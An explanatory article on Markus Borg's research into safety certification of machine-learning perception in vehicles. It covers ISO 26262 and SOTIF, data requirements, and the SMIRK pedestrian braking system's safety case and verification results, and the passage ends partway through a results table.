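# Markus Borg on certifying machine learning components in safety-critical vehicles

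## Where the car safety standards fit a trained model and where they do not

Markus Borg is a Swedish software engineering researcher who has studied since about 2016 how a car maker can show that a vehicle system is safe when part of it is a trained neural network. Borg began in compilers and safety-critical systems at the engineering company ABB, earned a doctorate at Lund University and took a research post at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden in 2015 (Borg, 2019, *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks*). Borg is now principal researcher at the software company CodeScene and adjunct associate professor at Lund, according to CodeScene's *Research and insights* page.

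The machine learning component is usually a deep neural network (DNN), a model with many layers of adjustable weights. Training on examples sets the weights, and no programmer writes them. In cars, DNNs mostly interpret camera images to find pedestrians, lane markings and other vehicles. Another part of the system then brakes or steers based on the result, so an error in the network can injure someone.

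### How ISO 26262 grades risk

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011 as the automotive version of a general standard for electrical and electronic systems. Under the standard, a hazard is anything that could injure people or damage their health because the "item", the vehicle system under study, malfunctions. Developers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and then refine the goals into requirements for the system, its hardware and its software.

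A hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, depends on three judgements. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability (C1 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm. Only the worst value on all three gives ASIL D. Each step down on any of them lowers the result by one grade, and a hazard below A is rated QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If a fault steers a car towards oncoming traffic, for example, the injuries could be fatal, the situation arises on most drives, and few drivers could react in time, so the hazard is rated ASIL D. If drivers could normally correct the steering, it would be rated ASIL C.

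A hazard's ASIL grade passes to the safety goal and then to the requirements, where it sets how rigorous development must be. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives error handling as an example. For an ASIL C item, the only mechanism the standard highly recommends is graceful degradation, a controlled drop to reduced function. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

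At the end, the developers present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is adequately safe in a specific context. For a driving function, that context includes the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions in which the function is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce the standard's approach to software to the principle that enough rigour in development brings the residual risk from software failure down to an acceptable level. The evidence consists largely of proof that engineers took the prescribed steps, with measured error rates playing a smaller part. That proof is useful only to the extent that the steps reveal something about the product.

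### Why code review and coverage reveal little about weights

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They reasoned that engineers write the behaviour of conventional software as source code, but for a DNN they choose a network layout and training data. Training then sets what may be hundreds of millions of weights. Such a network will sometimes fail on new input, and in 2018 Borg and his colleagues saw no way to analyse when. Yet if developers class the network as a software unit, they must follow Part 6 of ISO 26262, which prescribes inspecting the implementation and measuring structural coverage.

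In an inspection, engineers read source code against its specification, looking for errors such as a reversed comparison, an unhandled case, or a distance in metres passed to a function that takes feet. This works because each line expresses part of the intended logic in a form they can check. They cannot inspect a DNN's weights this way. Each weight affects the response to a great many images, and nobody can tell from its value whether the network will miss a person in a wheelchair. Reviewers can still read the ordinary code that loads the network and does the arithmetic, but that code would be the same however well the network detected people.

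Structural coverage measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Statement coverage counts the statements executed, and branch coverage counts the outcomes taken at each decision. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if an obstacle is near and the car is moving", three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each false in turn. A gap in coverage points to untested behaviour or to code that no requirement calls for. A typical DNN, however, has hardly any branches. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute nearly every statement and leave the detection of pedestrians untested.

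Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, roughly the share of the network's units that a set of test images activates. Salay and Czarnecki think such metrics can serve the intent of the original requirement. That seems optimistic, since an inactive unit does not indicate a missing function the way an unexecuted branch does. In a single-authored text, Borg describes code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing as "not directly applicable" to DNNs, which leaves room for adapted versions.

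Both techniques also require a written specification of what the component should do. Nobody has written a complete one for recognizing pedestrians. "Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing upright" describes many pedestrians but misses anyone seated or half hidden behind a parked car. A training set cannot replace the specification, because it is finite and tends to contain few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

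Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in Part 6 remains usable when a component has no specification or its implementation is unreadable. They gave each recommended method a weight of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2, then averaged the weighted share over the four ASILs. With a readable implementation but no specification, the share is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, it is 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. These scores depend on their own judgement of which methods still work. The scores also cover each obstacle separately, while a DNN that detects pedestrians has both.

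"Largely contravenes" still slightly overstates the conflict. In the body of its journal version, *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) limits the conflict to "certain process requirements", especially in verification (checking a system against its requirements) and validation (checking that it is safe in its intended use). Salay and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the 34 unit-level techniques do not apply to machine learning, while the rest apply directly or after adaptation. But most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged belong to the lower ASILs, so the standard fits machine learning worst where the risk is highest.

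### The evidence from the SMILE project

Borg and co-authors reached their conclusion in SMILE, a joint project of RISE, AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. The partners held six workshops with industry experts, focusing on the simple case of a camera-based classifier that reports whether an animal is on the road. Missing an animal could lead to a collision, while a false alarm could trigger an emergency stop with another car close behind. Participants spent much of the time discussing robustness, which they tended to translate as "something you can trust".

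The experts mostly raised open questions about ISO 26262. They asked whether a DNN is a software unit or a component, what complete test coverage of one would mean, and whether developers could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's target values for such failures. The last question matters a good deal, because engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures as unavoidable, whereas Salay and Czarnecki read the standard to mean that every failed software test is serious at every ASIL. A trained model normally fails some of its tests.

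Alongside the workshops, the researchers reviewed the literature by snowballing, or following each paper's references and the later papers that cite it. They began with 14 papers and ended with 64. Of these, 29 date from 2002 to 2007, when the main topic was neural networks for adaptive flight control, and 25 date from 2013 to 2016, when the main topic was cars. None of the solutions in these papers addressed how to specify requirements or how to integrate learned components with conventional ones.

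The third source was an online survey of 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive sector and 14 in aerospace, and 38 of the 49 were based in Europe. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight reported no knowledge of it.

| Survey item | Respondents out of 49 |
| --- | --- |
| Agree that machine learning will be important in their organisation's safety-critical applications | 29 |
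| Agree that their organisation finds its verification and validation particularly difficult | 29 |
| Believe their organisation is well prepared | 10 |
| Rate robustness an "extremely important" challenge | 29 |
| Rate simulated test cases an "extremely promising" solution | 18 |

Another 12 respondents called simulated test cases moderately promising. Probabilistic methods, which the academic papers proposed often, came last.

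Borg and colleagues recruited a convenience sample by inviting the extended SMILE network and advertising in LinkedIn groups, so the percentages describe the respondents and can't be generalized to the industry. The survey is also not a fully independent check on the workshops, because the invitations went to people around the same project. Its rating questions did not cover whether ISO 26262 conflicts with DNNs. That finding comes from the text of the standard, earlier analyses such as Salay's, and the workshops. The argument about review and coverage does not depend on the survey.

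### What SOTIF adds

Even a perfectly adapted Part 6 would leave a gap, because ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions. A network can miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when the camera, the processor and the code all work as built. ISO 21448, Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards like this, which arise because the system's intended function is insufficient. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate attacks. It came out in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

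Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, treat SOTIF as a complement to ISO 26262, which continues to apply. They describe its process as a loop:

1. The team analyses the risks that follow from the requirements. It records a risk as acceptable if the possible harm is tolerable. Otherwise it looks for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, and judges whether the system would respond acceptably.
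2. If the response is not acceptable, the team modifies the function, updates the requirements and repeats the analysis. It might add a second sensor or narrow the ODD.
3. Once the analysis is satisfactory, the team verifies by testing that the system meets its requirements in the known hazardous scenarios. A failure leads back to modification.
4. The team then searches for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of. Any that it finds join the known ones. Finally it estimates how likely the car is to meet those that remain, and it either accepts the residual risk or modifies the function again.

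SOTIF suits a trained model better than ISO 26262 does because it assumes that perception is imperfect and is concerned with whether the consequences are tolerable. But it does not replace the software requirements in Part 6 that do not fit such a model. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while SOTIF was still in draft, noted that it addresses performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle-level tests, but sets no requirements for developing the software. The 2022 paper similarly criticises SOTIF for stating at a high level what a safety case must provide, leaving each organisation to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Borg and colleagues later did this for SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian braking system.

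### Safety around the network

SOTIF was unpublished during SMILE, and the group did not know its contents. They recommended seeking safety in the surrounding system rather than inside the network. The main device is a safety cage, an independent mechanism that monitors a model in operation and rejects input or output that the model should not be trusted with. In the SMILE design, the cage compares each input with the region covered by the training data. When an input differs too much from that data, control passes to a "safe track" that contains no machine learning and can be developed and certified by traditional means.

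ISO 26262 permits ASIL decomposition, in which developers divide a safety requirement between redundant and sufficiently independent elements. Borg and colleagues take up a proposal by Heckemann and co-authors for a cage that monitors sensor data and triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop, before the vehicle enters an unsafe state. The complex control function could then follow ordinary quality management, while the simpler cage would meet the higher ASIL.

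This approach depends on the cage being simple. Checking that the car keeps a minimum distance from the obstacle ahead is simple, but checking that a camera image resembles several hundred thousand training images is not. The best tools for the image check may be learned or statistical models, in which case the Part 6 problem applies to the cage too. Borg and colleagues believed that the technology for detecting novel input was ready, but they did not test this in the SMILE study. They also cited other researchers' warnings that a classifier's own confidence is unreliable in regions with little training data, which is where the cage has to act, and that different systems may each need their own tailored cage.

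Support for the cage came mainly from workshop participants, who urged the researchers to pursue it. The survey did not list it among the solutions to rate, although one automotive architect wrote that any autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails". Survey respondents supported the group's second recommendation, heavy use of simulated system tests. A simulator can stage rare and dangerous traffic situations that no one would arrange on a public road, and it tests the whole chain from camera to brake. How well the results apply to real driving depends on how closely the simulation matches real sensors and streets.

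The third recommendation was to learn from aerospace. The guidance from NASA-sponsored work on neural networks in flight control was to keep the training data, network architecture and learning algorithm under configuration management, so that everyone knows exactly which version a test applies to, and to write requirements for what knowledge the network should acquire. Car makers could adopt both practices with little change. Borg and colleagues only hypothesized that knowledge would transfer more widely, and some caution is warranted because the flight controllers predate DNNs.

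### Changing the standard or working within it

Borg and co-authors did not believe in "quick fixes" to ISO 26262 and thought that new standards would probably have to bridge the gap. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), which Henriksson wrote with Borg and Cristofer Englund, made a more incremental proposal. It identified three adaptations as critically needed for engineering that complies with ISO 26262, concerning training, model sensitivity and test case design.

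Salay and Czarnecki carried this approach furthest. They went through Part 6 requirement by requirement, keeping what still worked, rewriting what did not and adding new requirements to fill gaps they saw. The first addition is a decision gate that allows developers to use machine learning only if a programmed component cannot do the job acceptably. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres passes this gate because the task cannot be specified completely, whereas detecting obstacles within 10 metres can be specified completely and done with lidar or radar and signal processing.

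For functions that do pass, the two authors replace the complete specification with the strongest partial one available and add requirements on the data set. A partial specification can contain necessary conditions. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than eight feet tall, the system can reject any taller detection. It can also contain invariants. If *F* is the classifier and *g* is a change that should not matter, such as added snow, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) should hold for every image *I*. Engineers can use such rules to generate training data, test the finished model and monitor it on the road. The two authors also add requirements for developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the task, and to establish why a test passed as well as whether it did.

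In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) keep the text of ISO 26262 unchanged and follow it together with SOTIF. They assign each machine learning activity to one of the documents, or work products, that ISO 26262 already requires. They argue that a new standard would take a lot of time and negotiation and might contradict existing ones. They also reject the approach of Henriksson, Borg and Englund, who place the learned component at the level of a software unit. Radlak and colleagues think the work has to begin in the concept phase, with the definition of the whole item.

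Their example is a lane-keeping system whose operational design domain (ODD) is a dry highway in daylight at up to 120 km/h. The hazard analysis records that the model may misread an unfamiliar lane pattern, and the safety goal is to prevent lane departure. The technical safety concept calls for two different algorithms on separate cameras, with a vote between them. The safety analysis then finds that both networks have a similar architecture and the same training data, so they are likely to fail on the same images. Validation shows that the system does not recognise rain and lets the driver switch it on outside its ODD.

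The case for an early start is convincing, because two diverse networks may need two graphics processors, and a team that first considers machine learning at the software stage may find that the hardware can support only one. But the lane-keeping project is an illustration, and its authors call its thresholds arbitrary. Radlak and colleagues present the scheme as preliminary and say that full validation would be beyond existing manufacturers. They also decline to discuss which testing techniques apply to machine learning, where Borg and co-authors found the standard inadequate. The two proposals are therefore more compatible than their authors' disagreement suggests, since Radlak and colleagues say which document should hold the evidence and Salay and Czarnecki say more about what the evidence should be.

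Neither settles how much evidence is enough, and SOTIF still does not. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, examined 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. They found no unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures, so different parties may judge the same measure by different methods. They also found little on how to include driver behaviour in the analysis, and continuing problems with unknown scenarios, data quality and differences between simulation and real driving. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, says that ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, does not define how an AI system achieves an ASIL.

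The lack of common criteria matters most at the last step of the SOTIF loop, where the team must decide whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough. Two competent teams with the same test results could reasonably decide differently.

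## Specifying the data as carefully as the software

To judge whether the evidence for a system is sufficient, an assessor has to see which evidence belongs to which safety requirement. Engineers show this with trace links, which connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In the 2019 abstract *Explainability First!*, Borg describes complete traceability as the backbone of the safety case and asks what happens when a link from a safety requirement ends in a deep neural network.

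Borg first raised the question in a position paper with Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, published in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017). Their example was the requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians. They suggested three places where the trace might end: a safety cage around the network, a model of the network that humans can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. The 2019 abstract lists five candidates. Borg doesn't say how useful each would be to an assessor, but some would be much more useful than others.

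| Where the trace ends | What an assessor could learn | What would remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code that calls a machine learning library | Whether images reach the network in the right format and its output reaches the brakes | How well the network detects anyone |
| The trained model | Which version is in the car, and which test results belong to it | Why it passes or fails |
| The model's architecture | Its size, speed and general suitability for the task | What it learned in training |
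| The weights | The exact identity of the model | What any single weight contributes |
| Training examples | Which people, distances and conditions the model could learn from | Whether it did learn from them |

Borg expected to need several of these, because safety evidence "tends to aim at exhaustiveness". The training examples stand out because engineers can inspect and count them and specify their contents in advance. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) start from a similar difficulty, that engineers typically cannot refine the requirements for neural network applications into the low-level ones programmers work from. They propose other traces as replacements.

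### What the data must contain

To specify the data for SMIRK, their simulated braking system, Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case of a machine learning component. The third of its six stages concerns data. Under AMLAS, the data must make it possible for a model to meet its safety requirements, but cannot guarantee that it will. SMIRK's safety case therefore also depends on the model, its tests and a safety cage.

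The data have their own specification, with 20 data requirements. Each is a numbered, checkable statement of what a training or test data set must contain. The team adapted most of them from work by Gauerhof and co-authors on pedestrian detection at crossings, and grouped them under four qualities:

- Relevant data match the ODD. Every image must show a road from a vehicle's perspective, and an image with pedestrians must contain exactly one, because SMIRK's ODD allows no more.
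- Complete data cover the full range of those conditions. They must include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h.
- Balanced data represent the relevant groups and cases fairly. The requirements concern gender, age, and the presence of both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without a pedestrian.
- Accurate data have correct labels. A bounding box, the rectangle that marks a pedestrian in an image, must enclose the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does.

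Gauerhof and co-authors used the word "sufficient" in their completeness requirements. The SMIRK team deliberately replaced it with more specific wording, which makes it easier for an outsider to find a gap.

### From one requirement to the simulated scenes

A traceability matrix connects SMIRK's 12 machine learning requirements to the data requirements. The broadest requirement is to identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. It is linked to 18 of the 19 data requirements in the matrix, which does little to narrow an assessor's search.

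SMIRK must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres when they are up to 80 metres away. The matrix links this to four data requirements, the one on distances and the three on accuracy. To meet the distance requirement, the team wrote scripts in which pedestrians start crossing at 10 to 100 metres from the car, in steps of 10. They then confirmed the range by plotting the distances in the finished data.

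They relied on the simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, to make the boxes accurate. It records exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script then draws the box. In one published example, the box labelled as correct is still much too large, probably because of a single pixel of the pedestrian below a visible arm. That box fully meets the requirements but is a poor guide to where the person is.

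The weakest link in the matrix is between the 10 per cent limit on the size of the box and the 50 centimetres. The team took the limit from Gauerhof and co-authors and gave no calculation connecting the two figures. The matrix shows that the two requirements are related, but an assessor cannot tell from it whether meeting one is enough to meet the other. The matrix also has no column for the requirement to include positive and negative examples, which later turned out to matter.

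In the scripts, pedestrians cross from the left at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which gives 4 × 7 × 10 = 280 scenarios. Another 280 cover crossings from the right. Pedestrians also walk or run towards the car or away from it, at four speeds and seven sideways positions, which gives 4 × 7 = 28 scenarios in each direction. The total is 280 + 280 + 28 + 28 = 616 scenarios for each pedestrian figure, or 4,928 for all eight figures.

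Five basic shapes represent objects that should not trigger the brakes: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. Each crosses the road from two sides, at ten distances and one speed, giving 100 scenarios. The car stands still, and its camera takes ten images a second. The resulting data, including labels, takes up about 185 gigabytes.

These scenarios do not fully match the requirements because no pedestrian stands still. The pedestrians move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, and the fastest speed, 14.4 km/h, is close to the required 15. The team argued that it had met the requirement on pace because the bounding boxes vary in shape, which indicates walking and running. That argument does not cover a person standing in the road, although the later system tests included some stationary pedestrians.

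### Why the child appears only in the verification data

The team divided the data into three sets and gave each its own figures and shapes.

| Data set | Purpose | Pedestrian figures | Shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Training and tuning the model | Casual man, business casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Testing by the developers | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
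| Verification | Independent testing before release | Business woman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Dividing the images at random would have put nearly identical ones in both the training and the test data, because the same simulated figure in the same clothes crosses the same road hundreds of times. The model could then have scored well by memorising eight figures. Engineers call this overlap data leakage. It is also a concern in industry, and *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) deals with practitioners' views of it. Within the development set, the team used about 80 per cent of the images for training and the rest for tuning, and kept frames from the same sequence together.

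Separating whole figures makes verification a harder and more useful test, because the model has never seen a child before. It also complicates the claim of balance. The team compared SMIRK's figures with Swedish accident statistics:

| Group | Share of population | Share of pedestrian deaths | Share of SMIRK data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children and young adults (0–19) | 23% | 12% | 12.5% |
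| Men (20 and over) | 39% | 57% | 50% |
| Women (20 and over) | 38% | 31% | 37.5% |

The team wanted the mix of people in its data to resemble that of the people killed, then raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. But the last column combines all three data sets. The development set, the only one that determines the model's weights, contains two men, one woman and no children. A fairness requirement applied to each set separately would have exposed this.

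### Inspection, retraining and version history

The data specification went through a Fagan inspection, a formal review method from the 1970s. The lead authors first explained the document and gave each reviewer a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise. Each reviewer then read it alone and noted problems. Two weeks later they met, went through the entire document and compared findings. The authors corrected the problems, and the reviewers who had found them checked the corrections.

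Because the reviewers first read alone, the team could also estimate how many problems they had missed, using a method called capture-recapture. The more the reviewers' separate findings overlap, the fewer problems are likely to remain. A parallel inspection of the system requirements led the team to add two, on recognizing pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. The reviewers all worked in automotive research and development, but they came from the project's partner organisations, so this was not an outside assessment.

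Every correction appears as a separate change in the project's public version history. RISE's *SMIRK* repository also requires a review before outside contributions enter the main branch. The team wrote automated tests that compare new images with the existing ones. A batch of night images, for example, would stand out by its colours.

Such records matter because new training data can invalidate earlier evidence. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) discuss this in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* under the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training on new images adjusts the same weights that the network uses for the old ones, so improving the network in one situation can cause errors in another. If a team retrains a pedestrian detector on images of snow, the earlier test results for sunny days apply only to the previous network, and the team has to repeat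 those tests before relying on the results.

The 2021 paper describes how a fictional supplier, "Company X", would handle this. A tool called DVC would record the version of each data set, and another, CML, would track which experiment produced which model. Automated statistical tests would check every new model for deterioration. A logged processing pipeline would preserve data lineage, the record of where data came from and what was done to them. After an accident, investigators could then recover the model and its training data and reproduce the output.

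Borg and co-authors add that the logs could be used to find which training data were decisive for a particular prediction. Version control can identify all the images used to train a model, but not how much each one influenced a prediction. They propose no method for measuring that influence.

Company X is an illustration, so this remains a plan. SMIRK had an easier task because anyone with its scripts and the simulator can regenerate all its data, whereas a manufacturer cannot regenerate a winter of road recordings. Even SMIRK's data were too large for its code repository, and no project partner volunteered to host them long term. The non-profit AI Sweden eventually agreed to do so.

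### How complete is "complete"?

SMIRK's team used the simulator's object catalogue, instead of traffic observations and accident statistics, to define who might be on the road, and judged the data's completeness against it. All the children in the catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men. A data set can therefore include every type of pedestrian in the specification but no girls. The 2021 plan for Company X was more ambitious and included consultation with groups that represent elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children.

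Negative examples are also difficult to specify, because nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so images without pedestrians are almost all alike. These images make up 1.98 per cent of the development data (1.75 per cent show no object and 0.23 per cent show the cylinder). The cylinders were essential for teaching the model to tell people from basic shapes. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data. They also expect data management to be one of the two AMLAS stages that would change most for a real car.

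Seven group interviews with 19 practitioners, held between December 2021 and April 2022, provide evidence on how companies work with real data. The participants came from three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier and an annotation company, which labels images for others. Borg co-authored both papers on these interviews, so they are not independent of each other or of his other work. Even so, the findings suggest that SMIRK's approach would be hard to repeat in industry.

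Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, found that practitioners could often work out the accuracy a vehicle function needs, but had more trouble turning that into requirements on data and annotations. One explained that developers have to translate system requirements into data requirements, and that with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". There is the same gap between SMIRK's 50-centimetre and 10 per cent figures.

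Another participant doubted that anyone could define coverage for child pedestrians. Bounding box size and surrounding conditions are possible measures, but the participant still asked, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" This question does not arise for SMIRK because it includes only one child. A third participant pointed out that measurable image qualities such as sharpness have no simple relationship to model performance.

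Human annotators may also disagree about the correct label, a problem that doesn't arise when labels come straight from a simulator. During a lane change, for instance, they may disagree about which lane the car is in. Some customers send the annotation company precise accuracy requirements that turn out to be impossible to meet with the images they supply. One participant described developing the data specification step by step with suppliers, through experiments, because a detailed one is hard to write in advance.

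Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, looked for the causes. They found a lack of common metrics for the variation in a data set, opaque data selection, and few guidelines for annotation. Conventional purchasing arrangements also made it hard for companies to develop data together. At a workshop with 25 people from industry, five of whom had also been interviewed for the study, data selection received the most votes as an important issue, but it got only 13 per cent of 46 votes, so the ranking is weak evidence. All the interviewees worked in the Swedish automotive industry, although some of the companies have foreign owners.

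More recent work concentrates on annotation. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) is about managing annotation requirements for autonomous driving, and *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a way to write them down. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) is about requirements debt, the problems that build up when teams leave requirements vague or unwritten. A shared format could reduce misunderstandings between a manufacturer and its annotators, but they would still have to work out how accurate a label must be for the car to brake in time.

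## Building and testing the safety case

The safety case has to show an assessor that the finished car will brake for people and not otherwise, which a good data specification does not do. Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case for SMIRK because the standards leave each developer to work out the evidence and the argument, and researchers had no public system on which to study the details.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason. Machine learning has no established safety practice and designs vary widely, so developers have to explain why what they did was enough. A safety case suits a DNN because the argument can combine evidence about the data, the tests and the rest of the car without anyone having to read the weights. But an assessor has to judge whether the whole argument is convincing, which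 is harder than checking that a team took prescribed steps.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It requires 34 artifacts, lettered A to HH. Six are template arguments and six are the completed versions of those templates. The other 22 include specifications, data sets, logs, test results and the model itself.

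| Stage | What the developer must establish | Main evidence for SMIRK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements fall to the learned component | System description, ODD, hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | What those requirements mean for the model | Numerical targets, formal inspection |
| 3. Data | That the data are good enough to train and test it | Data requirements, three data sets, validation results |
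| 4. Learning | That the developers trained a suitable model | Training log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | That it meets the targets on data kept from its developers | Independent test results |
| 6. Deployment | That it still does so inside the complete system | Simulated driving tests, log of erroneous behaviour |

Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. SMIRK's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. In stage 5, this depends on three claims about testing: the results meet the targets, the verification data are sufficient, and the test platform represents the one on which the system will operate. The last claim is very easy to support for SMIRK because the system operates only in the simulator used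 to test it, but it could be the hardest to support for a real car.

### From radar alarm to brake

SMIRK's ODD is a rural asphalt road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Within these limits, the system works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision on the assumption that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
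2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5, an open-source object detector. This DNN has about 7.5 million weights and draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
3. If it finds one, the safety cage checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It also applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
4. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full power.

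Each step after the radar alarm can only prevent braking. Extra checks therefore reduce false alarms but create new ways to miss a person.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. Missing a pedestrian has very high severity, but controllability is also high because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, or braking for something that is not a pedestrian, has high severity and very low controllability because the driver cannot counteract it. The assessment of ghost braking seems to assume a busier road than SMIRK's, which has no following cars.

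These ratings explain why the cage leaves the driver in control when the input is unfamiliar. That is reasonable for a driver assistance system, but it would not work in a car without a driver.

### The targets and how to measure them

The main targets apply when the radar indicates a collision in under four seconds:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy.
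- It misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres, which the team writes as 0.1 per cent.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive frames, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame.

The team took the 93 per cent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it. The paper does not derive the figure from an acceptable number of collisions. Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

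The five-frame target is stricter than it looks, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. If the component misses each frame independently with probability *p*, the chance of at most one miss in five frames is

(1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

At *p* = 0.07, this is 0.696 + 0.262 = 0.958, so a detector that misses 7 per cent of frames would pass only about 95.8 per cent of sequences. To pass 99 per cent, it would need a miss rate near 3.3 per cent, less than half the limit in the second target.

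The term "false positive" also needs careful interpretation. The team compares the predicted box with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A result of at least 0.5 counts as a correct detection, and anything lower counts as a false positive. In one example, the model finds the pedestrian but draws a box that is far too large, so it scores 0.4. The test records a false positive even though braking would be right. One of the main lessons Borg and colleagues report is that project teams need training in detection metrics because they are so unintuitive.

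Training produces a series of candidate models, and a formula called a fitness function selects the one to keep. Choosing that formula is a safety decision, because the formula partly determines which errors the finished car will make. YOLOv5's default formula gives 90 per cent of the weight to average performance over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The SMIRK team used only the score at 0.5, because a simpler measure is easier to explain in a safety case. A formula could also give extra weight to children.

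### How the safety cage recognises unfamiliar input

The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. SMIRK's version compresses its input by about 97 per cent. Because it learned from the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If *x* is the original, *x*′ the reconstruction and *n* the number of values in each, the error is

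(1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)².

The cage rejects the detection if this value exceeds 0.004. The team set the threshold so that the number of rejected images in its tuning data roughly matched the number showing a cylinder, the only non-human shape used in development.

At first the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a cube took up too little of the picture to affect the error much. The team then gave it only the contents of the detected box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. But it still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the check is off for objects less than 10 metres away. Once the cage has rejected an object, it continues to do so whatever later frames show.

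### Results on unseen images

Engineers from Infotiv, who had not helped develop the model, led the verification. They used 208,884 images of figures and shapes that were absent from the training data.

| Target | Limit | Model alone | With safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
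| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that the component met every requirement, but it fails the last one as written. Because 99 per cent of sequences must pass, at most 1 per cent may fail. The team judged the result against a limit of 3 per cent and did not explain the difference.

The misses also come in runs. With the cage, the component missed about 2 per cent of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4 per cent of sequences would fail under the formula above, roughly a sixth of the actual share.

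The cage rejected every basic shape and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, a reduction the model needed to meet its target. But it also raised misses from 210 to 2,972. The results for separate slices of the data show where the misses occurred.

| Slice of the verification data | Images | Misses, model alone | Misses, with cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
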